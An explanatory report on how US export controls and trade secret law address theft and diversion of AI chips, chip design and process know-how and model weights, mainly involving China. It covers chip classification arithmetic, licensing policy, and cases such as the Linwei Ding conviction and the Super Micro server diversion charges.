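# Export controls and trade secret law against state-linked theft of AI chip and model know-how

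## What can be stolen, and the two kinds of law that guard it

Governments rely mainly on export controls and trade secret law to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hardware and AI models from rival states. Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or technical information to certain places or recipients, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Trade secret law punishes those who take a company's valuable confidential information, or makes them compensate the company. The United States has written most of the rules and brought most of the cases, most of which concern transfers to China. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands hold much of the world's chipmaking knowledge and have their own laws.

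How much export controls or trade secret law can do depends on what a rival wants, because processors, design files and an engineer's experience cross borders in very different ways.

### Four things a rival can take

A finished AI chip is a processor built for the large volume of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run a model. A buyer who obtains ten thousand of them gains computing power but does not learn how to make more, and newer chips will overtake them within a few years. Someone has to buy the chips, pack them, describe them on a customs form and move them across a border, often through a third country, so the crimes surrounding them look like ordinary smuggling. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions two such cases: prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and Taiwanese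 prosecutors detained an employee of the chip designer Nvidia.

A government that wants to stop depending on foreign chips needs to know how to design and make them. Some of that knowledge is in files, such as circuit layouts, the settings for each step of a fabrication line, and the software that lets thousands of chips run as one machine. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for months. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets. He had copied text from internal documents into the notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former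 Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says they described, among other things, the architecture of Google's own AI chips.

The rest of the knowledge is in people's heads. An engineer who has spent ten years on a production line knows which settings fail and why, and much of that was never written down. The engineer takes it along when changing jobs. A rival that wants this knowledge has to hire people, which is slow, but an investigator may later find no file to use as evidence.

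Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of the US Congress, describes them as parameters that make the results of certain operations count for more or less. Anyone with the weights and the chips to run them can use the model without paying for its training, and can retrain it, for instance to remove its refusals. Weights are stored as a digital file, which is very large but can be copied like any other. Some developers let anyone download their weights, so these "open-weight" models don't need to be stolen.

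The answers a model gives are the easiest of these assets to reach, since the owner sells access to them. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to someone else's model and trains a new model on the answers, which gives it some of the original's abilities. The weights never leave the owner's servers and the copy is partial, but it can still be valuable. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models since late 2024. Companies that distil on this scale develop their models faster and more cheaply, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation could also undercut American limits on chip sales, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs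 Bite* (2026), because Chinese developers can draw on abilities that their rivals have already built.

### Export controls: permission in advance

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets one under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification* sets out four questions an exporter must answer before shipping anything: what the item's classification number is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it.

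An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) identifies an item's place on the US control list and determines which licence rules apply. Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under ECCN 3A090. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are labelled EAR99. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that most US commercial exports need no licence.

Identical chips can face different rules depending on the answers to the other three questions. A 3A090 chip needs a licence to go to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the latest rule, it has also needed one since 19 November 2026 to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Qualifying customers headquartered in the United States are excluded from that newer requirement. The recipient matters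 because BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For many of them, even EAR99 goods need a licence.

An export can require a licence because of its intended use alone. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a chip will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) justified this by saying that remote access through third countries could otherwise defeat the limits on shipping the chips themselves.

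An export need not be physical, either. The EAR cover technology, which they define as the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a controlled process recipe to Shanghai is an export. The rules also treat showing it to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California as an export, called a deemed export.

Export controls don't depend on whether the information is secret or who owns it. A chip designer willing to sell its own drawings to a Chinese customer needs a licence if the drawings are controlled technology, and a thief who sends the same drawings abroad breaks the same rule. However, the EAR don't cover information that its owner has already published, so export controls generally don't apply to an open-weight model.

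The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section reserves prison for people who wilfully skip the licence, but it lets the government impose civil fines without proving wilfulness. It also provides for the loss of export privileges. BIS's *Penalties* explains that a person who loses these privileges may not take part in any transaction under the EAR, and no one else may take part in one with them. Losing them may be the most important penalty for a foreign company whose managers will never appear in an American court.

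### Trade secret law: a remedy after the event

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A company that is careless with its files may therefore have no trade secret to defend. Plans, formulas, processes and computer code can all qualify, whether tangible or intangible and however they are stored. A chip layout, a fabrication recipe and a set of unpublished weights can each be a trade secret without an official first putting them on a list.

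Trade secret law also allows others to obtain the same knowledge through reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it, or through independent derivation. Neither counts as improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. A competitor who buys a chip on the open market and takes it apart layer by layer is therefore not stealing a trade secret. It is much less clear whether a developer who puts millions of questions to a model is doing something comparable.

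When someone steals a secret, two federal crimes may apply, both in the U.S. Code chapter that opens with the section *Economic espionage*. Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) covers taking a secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner. Economic espionage (section 1831) covers taking one with the intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls or one of its agents. The owner can also sue. Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* adds that a court may in some circumstances order the seizure of property before trial, which is the closest this law comes to prevention.

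A trade secret suit usually comes too late to contain stolen know-how. A court can order a thief to return a laptop and pay damages, but it cannot recall a copy already on a server in another country.

The table compares the two kinds of law in the United States. All penalties shown are maximums, and they come from the U.S. Code except for the dollar figure for civil export fines, which BIS set in January 2025 and adjusts each year for inflation.

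| | Export controls | Trade secret law |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | BIS licenses and fines; the Justice Department prosecutes crimes | The Justice Department prosecutes crimes; the owner can bring a civil suit |
| When | Before the transfer, with penalties for anyone who skips the licence | After the taking, or after an attempt or conspiracy to take |
| What they must prove | That the transfer broke the rules; for a crime, also that the person acted wilfully | That the information was a trade secret and the defendant knowingly stole it (crime) or misappropriated it (civil suit); for economic espionage, also intent or knowledge that a foreign state would benefit |
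| Against whom | Anyone, at home or abroad, who deals in an item under the EAR; BIS can cut off foreign firms that no court can reach | Defendants whom a US court can reach; acts abroad count if the offender is American or if part of the offence took place in the United States |
| Penalty | Crime: 20 years and $1 million. Civil: $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and loss of export privileges | Theft: 10 years. Economic espionage: 15 years and $5 million. Organisations: $5 million for theft or $10 million for espionage, or three times the secret's value if greater. Civil suit: damages |
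| Exempt | Published information; items that need no licence for that destination, recipient and use | Reverse engineering; independent derivation; information the owner did not protect; confidential disclosure of suspected crimes to officials or a lawyer |

Export controls and trade secret law both apply when someone steals a controlled file and sends it abroad. Only export controls can stop an owner who wants to sell abroad. When no ECCN describes the stolen know-how, only trade secret law applies. This is now the case for model weights, because the November 2026 rule deleted the one ECCN that BIS had written for them.

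The Economic Espionage Act of October 1996 created both trade secret crimes, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of May 2016 gave owners their right to sue in federal court. The present export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act, dates from August 2018. It authorises the president to regulate exports and, as GAO explains, directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, which keeps the control list and requires the licences. AI chips became a main target in October 2022, when BIS issued the first of a series of rules on advanced computing and chipmaking aimed at China. Morrison Foerster say the controls have expanded progressively since then, "albeit in fits and starts". A rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and controlled some model weights, but the next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule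 and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

### What "state-linked" means

A state-linked actor is a government body, a firm that a government owns or directs, or a person or firm acting for a government's benefit. Export controls often apply whether or not the actor is state-linked, because a destination in China may be enough to require a licence. A charge of economic espionage does require a link to a state, but the link depends on what the thief intended or knew, and prosecutors need not show that a government gave any orders. In the Ding case, a federal judge wrote that section 1831 contains no requirement that a foreign government "have sponsored or coordinated the trade secret theft", Courthouse News reported.

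Among people accused of state-linked theft, intelligence officers have the clearest tie to a foreign government. The U.S. Code counts any officer or employee of a foreign government as its agent, so an intelligence officer's trial would mainly concern what the officer did, with little room to dispute whom the officer worked for.

How the law applies to state-owned firms is disputed. The statute's term for them, "foreign instrumentality", covers any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, was the first to face charges under the 1996 Act, over secrets for making a white pigment. It claimed a foreign state's immunity from prosecution, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 2021 because courts read the immunity statute as requiring direct majority ownership by the state, which Pangang had not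 shown. A company can therefore face an espionage charge because of its ties to a government without sharing that government's immunity. The Justice Department dropped the case without explanation in July 2026, a week into the trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. In another case, a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, after a trial without a jury. The judge's one-page order gave no substantive reasons, Daily Journal reported, so it does not show whether prosecutors failed to prove the state link or the theft itself.

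Some private companies have a weaker link to the state, because their government may know what they are doing without ordering it or paying for it. The September 2026 advisory on distillation, for example, says that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The most disputed case is the private start-up that hopes for public money. China's government has made AI a national priority and runs schemes to recruit technical talent, so founders have good reason to pitch their companies as serving the country. Treating every firm that makes such a pitch as state-linked would cover a large part of the Chinese AI industry, but counting only orders and payments would miss firms that help the state without any formal tie. Ding had founded a company of this sort, and in August 2026 the judge threw out his espionage convictions but left those for theft in place. *Former Google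 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes the judge as finding that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government still sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding two months later.

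## Export controls on AI chips and the technology for making them

A US exporter must determine how an item is classified, where it is going, who the customer is and how it will be used. For AI chips, BIS has made classification largely a matter of arithmetic. The destination, customer and use then decide whether the sale needs a licence, unless an exception applies.

### Classifying a chip

ECCN 3A090 covers processors above a certain performance. Comparing chips is awkward, because one design may be fastest with 16-bit numbers and another with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to handle. BIS therefore multiplies speed by bit length. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, defines the result as total processing performance, or TPP:

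TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third. The industry counts each of these as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually take 2 × MacTOPS from the data sheet, where it is listed as TOPS or teraflops. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. The exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip works at several bit lengths, uses the highest total. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

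A second measure relates this figure to the size of the silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that chipmakers have used in their more advanced processes for about a decade. Density matters because a buyer could otherwise get around a TPP limit by connecting many small chips that each fall just under it.

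A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The less restricted 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92. BIS introduced this structure in October 2023 in the Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 version covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at high speed, and Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China.

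Nvidia's H100 and H20 illustrate the formula. The data sheet for the SXM version of the H100, made for large servers, lists 3,958 teraflops at 8 bits, but according to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros. BIS counts only the dense figure, which is half as large. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, uses the same silicon with much of its computing capacity switched off.

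| | H100 (SXM) | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense teraflops at 8 bits | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |
| Classification | 3A090.a | Below 3A090.a and 3A090.b |

The H100 has the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8, because it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to fit the rule, since its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and its density is a little under 3.2.

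The formula leaves out memory speed, however, and here the H20 is the better chip, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35 for the H100. A trained model that is writing an answer spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so the H20 is more useful for running models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company in this way without amending the list, and a chip that passes the arithmetic is therefore not necessarily free to go. (Three months later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.)

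BIS controls servers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 processor much as it controls the processor itself, under separate entries that include 4A090. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

### From classification to licence

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns or are under a US arms embargo, and China is in all three. The rule also added the five countries named earlier, including Indonesia and Brazil. Until then, the text of the regulations still required a licence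 to export 3A090.a chips to any country, a requirement left over from the January 2025 rule that BIS had long since stopped enforcing.

A sale to Japan would normally pass this test, but it may still need a licence because of the customer or the use. An exporter needs a licence if the customer is on the Entity List, or if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the customer itself is located. It also needs one if it knows that an item will help to build certain supercomputers or to produce advanced chips in China. Since November, the same has applied if it knows that the chips will serve Chinese companies from a data centre abroad. Under the EAR, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, and a seller who deliberately ignores the signs may count as knowing.

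A licence exception lets an exporter that meets set conditions ship without applying for a licence. The August 2026 text in the eCFR included exceptions for powerful graphics cards not designed or marketed for data centres, for data-centre chips in the less restricted 3A090.b class, and for some high-bandwidth memory. None of the exceptions allowed exporters to ship data-centre chips of the H100's class to China.

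The exporter must then apply for a licence. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require the application to include a purchase order or equivalent contract and the total TPP of everything in the application. BIS generally licenses no more units than the purchase order lists. The licence therefore covers a specific quantity for an identified customer, and a request for standing permission to sell would fail.

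### What BIS will license for China

Until January 2026, an application to send an H100-class chip to China faced a presumption of denial, which in practice meant a refusal. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which followed on 15 January, officials review an application case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

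The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, and BIS appears to have set the limits just above those figures. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains subject to the presumption of denial.

Under case-by-case review, the applicant must certify that the exports will not delay deliveries of the chip to American customers or use factory capacity that would have served them. A company's shipments of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before it leaves. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the applicant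 must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Some of these conditions are easy to verify. BIS can check shipment totals against invoices, and a laboratory can measure a chip. BIS has much more trouble finding out who logs in to a server in Shenzhen, and for that it depends largely on what the recipient tells the exporter.

The new policy also applies only to exports from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for chips re-exported to China from a third country and for chips sent to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A dealer in Malaysia with surplus H200s, for example, cannot use the new policy to sell them to China. Chips from a Taiwanese factory must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips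 Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds.

The November rule also focused mainly on third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as greatly increasing scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export rule. It took effect on publication, although shipments already on their way on 19 November may still arrive until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

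In December 2026, a Chinese company can lawfully buy limited numbers of H200s under licence, but it has almost no chance of a licence for a much better chip.

### Design files, recipes and design tools

Engineers first describe how signals should move through a chip's circuit. Design software turns that description into a layout file, usually in GDSII format, that gives the position of every shape on every layer. A factory makes masks from the layout and then takes the silicon through hundreds of steps, each with its own process recipe, meaning the conditions and settings for that step. Someone may steal know-how in any of these forms, and BIS covers them in several entries.

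The broadest technology entry is 3E001, which covers technology for developing or producing most items in the electronics part of the control list, including 3A090 chips. The layout of an H100 therefore needs a licence wherever the chip's technology is controlled. Entry 4E001 covers the equivalent technology for servers built around such chips, and 3D001 covers software specially designed for developing or producing the chips.

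Under the list's General Technology Note, these entries control only technology that is "required" for the listed item, which the EAR define as the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. The design of the circuit that lets an H100 multiply so quickly qualifies, but a manual for the factory's air conditioning does not. A good deal of manufacturing knowledge falls between these two examples because it would improve any modern chip, and lawyers could argue about whether it is "required" for an AI chip.

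BIS has avoided this argument for the newest transistors. Entry 3E905 covers the process technology for gate-all-around transistors regardless of what the finished chip is for. In these transistors, the controlling electrode surrounds the channel on every side. The eCFR text expressly includes process recipes and requires a licence for every destination, though an exception exists for some countries. The entry does not cover layout files, design tools, or technology for qualifying or maintaining factory equipment. A recipe for an older process, including the one that produces the H100, is controlled only if it is connected to a listed item or if the exporter knows it is going to an advanced chip factory in China. In the second case, the end-use rules apply even without a connection to a listed item.

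Among chip design tools, entry 3D006 covers those that turn a circuit description into a layout for gate-all-around chips, and entry 3D992 covers those for planning several dies in one package. Most commercial design software can be used to design a washing-machine controller as well as an AI processor, and it needs a licence for export to China only if the customer or the use requires one. In the Cadence case, described below, a licence was required because of the customer.

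One clause of 3E001 requires a licence to send technology for 3A090 chips out of China to anywhere else in the world. The clause makes sense because a Chinese design firm without an advanced factory at home gets its chips made by sending the layout file to a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) in Taiwan or South Korea.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia's processors are made mostly in Taiwan, so US controls that covered only exports from the United States would do little to restrict them. The foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9 of the EAR, extends US jurisdiction to certain items made abroad with US technology or software.

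The foreign direct product rule applies to items that meet two tests. To meet the first, an item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Almost all advanced chips meet this test, since the leading foundries all use American machines to etch, deposit and inspect layers, and their customers use American design software. The second test depends on the item's destination or recipient. One version of the rule covers chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds and are bound for a restricted country. Others cover specially marked companies on the Entity List, the first of which, in 2020, was Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and AI chips. If an item meets both tests, its maker needs a licence from BIS, even if neither the item nor the maker has ever been in the United States.

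A foreign manufacturer that ignores this rule risks losing its American suppliers. BIS cannot send inspectors into a Taiwanese factory at will, but it can forbid American companies to deliver the spare parts and software the factory needs to keep running. The rule's strength therefore depends on American toolmakers staying hard to replace, and Chinese buyers have a strong incentive to pay for substitutes.

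### Published information and fundamental research

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, the exemption for published information covers technology and software that people can obtain without restrictions on sharing them further, for example in a journal, at an open conference, in a library or on a public website. The text of published patents and the content of university catalogue courses are also exempt. The exemption applies only to information, so an H100 remains controlled even if its specifications are published.

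Section 734.8 also exempts fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption covers results that they intend to publish but have not yet published, so a Chinese doctoral student in California can work on a new transistor without a licence. It does not apply if a sponsor may veto publication, but it still applies if the sponsor only reviews the manuscript first to remove its own secrets or file a patent.

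Controlled material used in the research, however, stays controlled. If a foundry lends a university a 3E905 recipe, the recipe is still controlled technology even if the professor plans to publish the experiment's results.

### Convictions and penalties

The clearest case over design tools involves Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip design software. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Between 2015 and 2021 Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 over its supercomputers. The sales totaled about $45 million and went through an alias, Central South CAD Center, but employees in China knew that the customer was the university.

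Cadence sold its own products at the ordinary price, so there was no theft for trade secret law to address. The sales were a crime only because Cadence had no licence. The penalties came to about three times the value of the sales, but they were imposed four years after the last delivery, and nobody can take back the designs the university made in the meantime.

Smugglers of finished chips have also pleaded guilty. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. In the larger Super Micro case, discussed next, the broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

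### Charges that no court has yet decided

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, together with Sun and a sales official, Ruei-Tsang Chang. They alleged a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors say that a pass-through company posed as the customer, and that inspectors saw non-working dummies because the real servers had already left.

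A superseding indictment replaced the earlier charges on 8 December and added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the servers were going to China partly for Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and its customers. Oreskovic (2026) writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially tied Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

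If prosecutors are right, Super Micro's compliance check worked, but a senior insider got around it. The company put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025, and Nvidia stopped sales to Megaspeed that June. Prosecutors allege that Liaw knew of the hold and asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao instead, texting that Megaspeed was the real buyer. An order from Japan would have raised few questions about the destination.

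Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three counts, for conspiring to violate the export control statute, to smuggle goods, and to defraud the US government. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Inquisitr reports that Shao and Chang are fugitives and that Shao is probably in China. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it is investigating internally. Super Micro said in March that the defendants had broken its policies and that it was cooperating. The charges don't allege that Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, took part.

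The link to the Chinese state is also still an allegation. Prosecutors say that one of Shao's companies makes components for missile and radar systems, and that the customers included a conglomerate with military ties. None of the three counts requires proof of a link to the state, so prosecutors could win convictions for diverting the servers without establishing who the servers were for.

The same holds for Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian company called EarthMade Computer, whom federal agents arrested on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. According to Kovar (2026), *Feds Arrest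 Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, Lui allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with papers that named permissible customers, and had them re-exported to China. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Shipping companies normally receive money for moving goods, so a bank could notice payments this large in the opposite direction.

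### The dies that reached Huawei

Huawei's case involved chips made to order in Taiwan rather than smuggled American products. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also manufactures Nvidia's chips. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and the foreign direct product rule had barred TSMC from making such chips for it since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese design company with no open connection to Huawei, had placed the order. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese authorities, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

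Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in March 2025 that government officials put the number of dies at more than two million. The later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the stock would have been enough for about a million processors, less any that failed in packaging. That is more computing hardware than the total alleged in all the server cases above. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but that report is not a finding that TSMC knowingly broke the law.

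The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. The customer's word does not rebut the presumption, but an approved or authorised designer can do so by vouching for the chip's performance. The foundry or an approved packager can also rebut it by attesting that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The foundry can estimate this number from the die's area and the density of its own process, so a front company that lied about its customers could not easily disguise a large die.

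Under the rule, a chip designer's status still depended on where it has its headquarters. Until the end of 2026, designers from Taiwan and many allied countries count as authorised if they have no Chinese parent company and agree to report certain information. After that, they must also have applied for approval. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the remaining ways to avoid the restrictions for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised.

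### How many chips got through

Nobody has counted the diverted chips, and the estimates measure different things. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in June 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on public evidence of smuggling, and their range is wide because that evidence is thin. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the trade to estimate that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in the three months after the controls tightened in April 2025.

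SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure. Its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That figure measures electrical power, so the number of chips depends on which model is assumed. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which would make 1.5 gigawatts roughly 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips draw more power, so the number would be lower, perhaps 800,000. The total presumably covers several years, while Grunewald and Fist looked at one, so the two estimates are closer than they seem. But the summary does not explain how SemiAnalysis calculated its figure, which deserves less weight until someone can check the method.

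The court cases allow a rough comparison. Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, or $280,000 each. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 9,000 servers. With the usual eight processors each, they would hold about 70,000 chips, or fewer if the servers were newer and more expensive. This one alleged scheme would then account for half of the median estimate for all of 2024. Prosecutors may have found an exceptionally large share of the trade, but it seems more likely that the trade is larger than the median estimate, since investigators rarely find most of any kind of smuggling.

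Manufacturers say they can see little of the diversion. Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic reports. The claim has some merit, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, not to the data centres that use them. Yet Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, so it could see at least some way down the supply chain.

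### What the buyer of a diverted chip gets

A buyer of AI chips can get a lot of computing power. Ten thousand H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, close to what Meta reported for training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Companies that want to train or run models buy chips for this computing power, and chips obtained without an export licence provide just as much of it.

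A laboratory can reconstruct much of a chip's circuit by opening the package, removing the layers one at a time and photographing each under an electron microscope. The images don't show how the factory made the chip, including the temperatures and gas mixtures, the order of the steps, and the many settings that engineers tried and gave up because too few chips survived. Even a complete layout would be of limited use without machines able to print it, and BIS controls many of those machines in entry 3B001. The two million dies gave Huawei processors to sell, but once they run out, Huawei will need a factory that can make more.

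Taking a chip apart is generally not trade secret theft, because trade secret law exempts reverse engineering. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which protects chip layouts against copying, also allows others to reproduce a layout to analyse it and to use what they learn in their own original designs. Patents still apply, and a contract may forbid a customer to open the device. The law is less clear if the buyer obtained the chip by lying about its destination, because the trade secret statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. Prosecutors in the Super Micro and Lui cases have not alleged trade secret theft on that basis and rely on export and related charges.

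Export controls do cover one of the tools for this work. Entry 3D907 covers software that aligns the layers in electron microscope images of a chip and produces a layout file from them. Exporting this software to any destination requires a licence.

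## Export controls on model weights and on rented computing power

A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and a rival who obtains a copy doesn't need to buy, smuggle or make the chips used to train it. In January 2025 BIS wrote its first control on model weights as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. It never enforced the control and deleted it in November 2026. No other export rule has covered model weights in as much detail, so the control's problems are a good guide to what a successor would face.

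In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code. When they do not, competitors can work them out, which may be much easier than training new weights. BIS also reasoned that sending weights abroad increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. But it did not want to keep all weights in the United States, because American developers may need copies abroad to serve foreign customers well.

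### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters included any value a model learns in training, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), and the count of operations included later stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular purpose. A developer therefore could not stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

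Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 33,000 would need three months. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone may download, took a little over a third as many operations.

Open-weight models were exempt because the EAR do not cover published information. According to the National Law Review, the exemption extended to models derived from them, unless the developer had added enough further training of its own.

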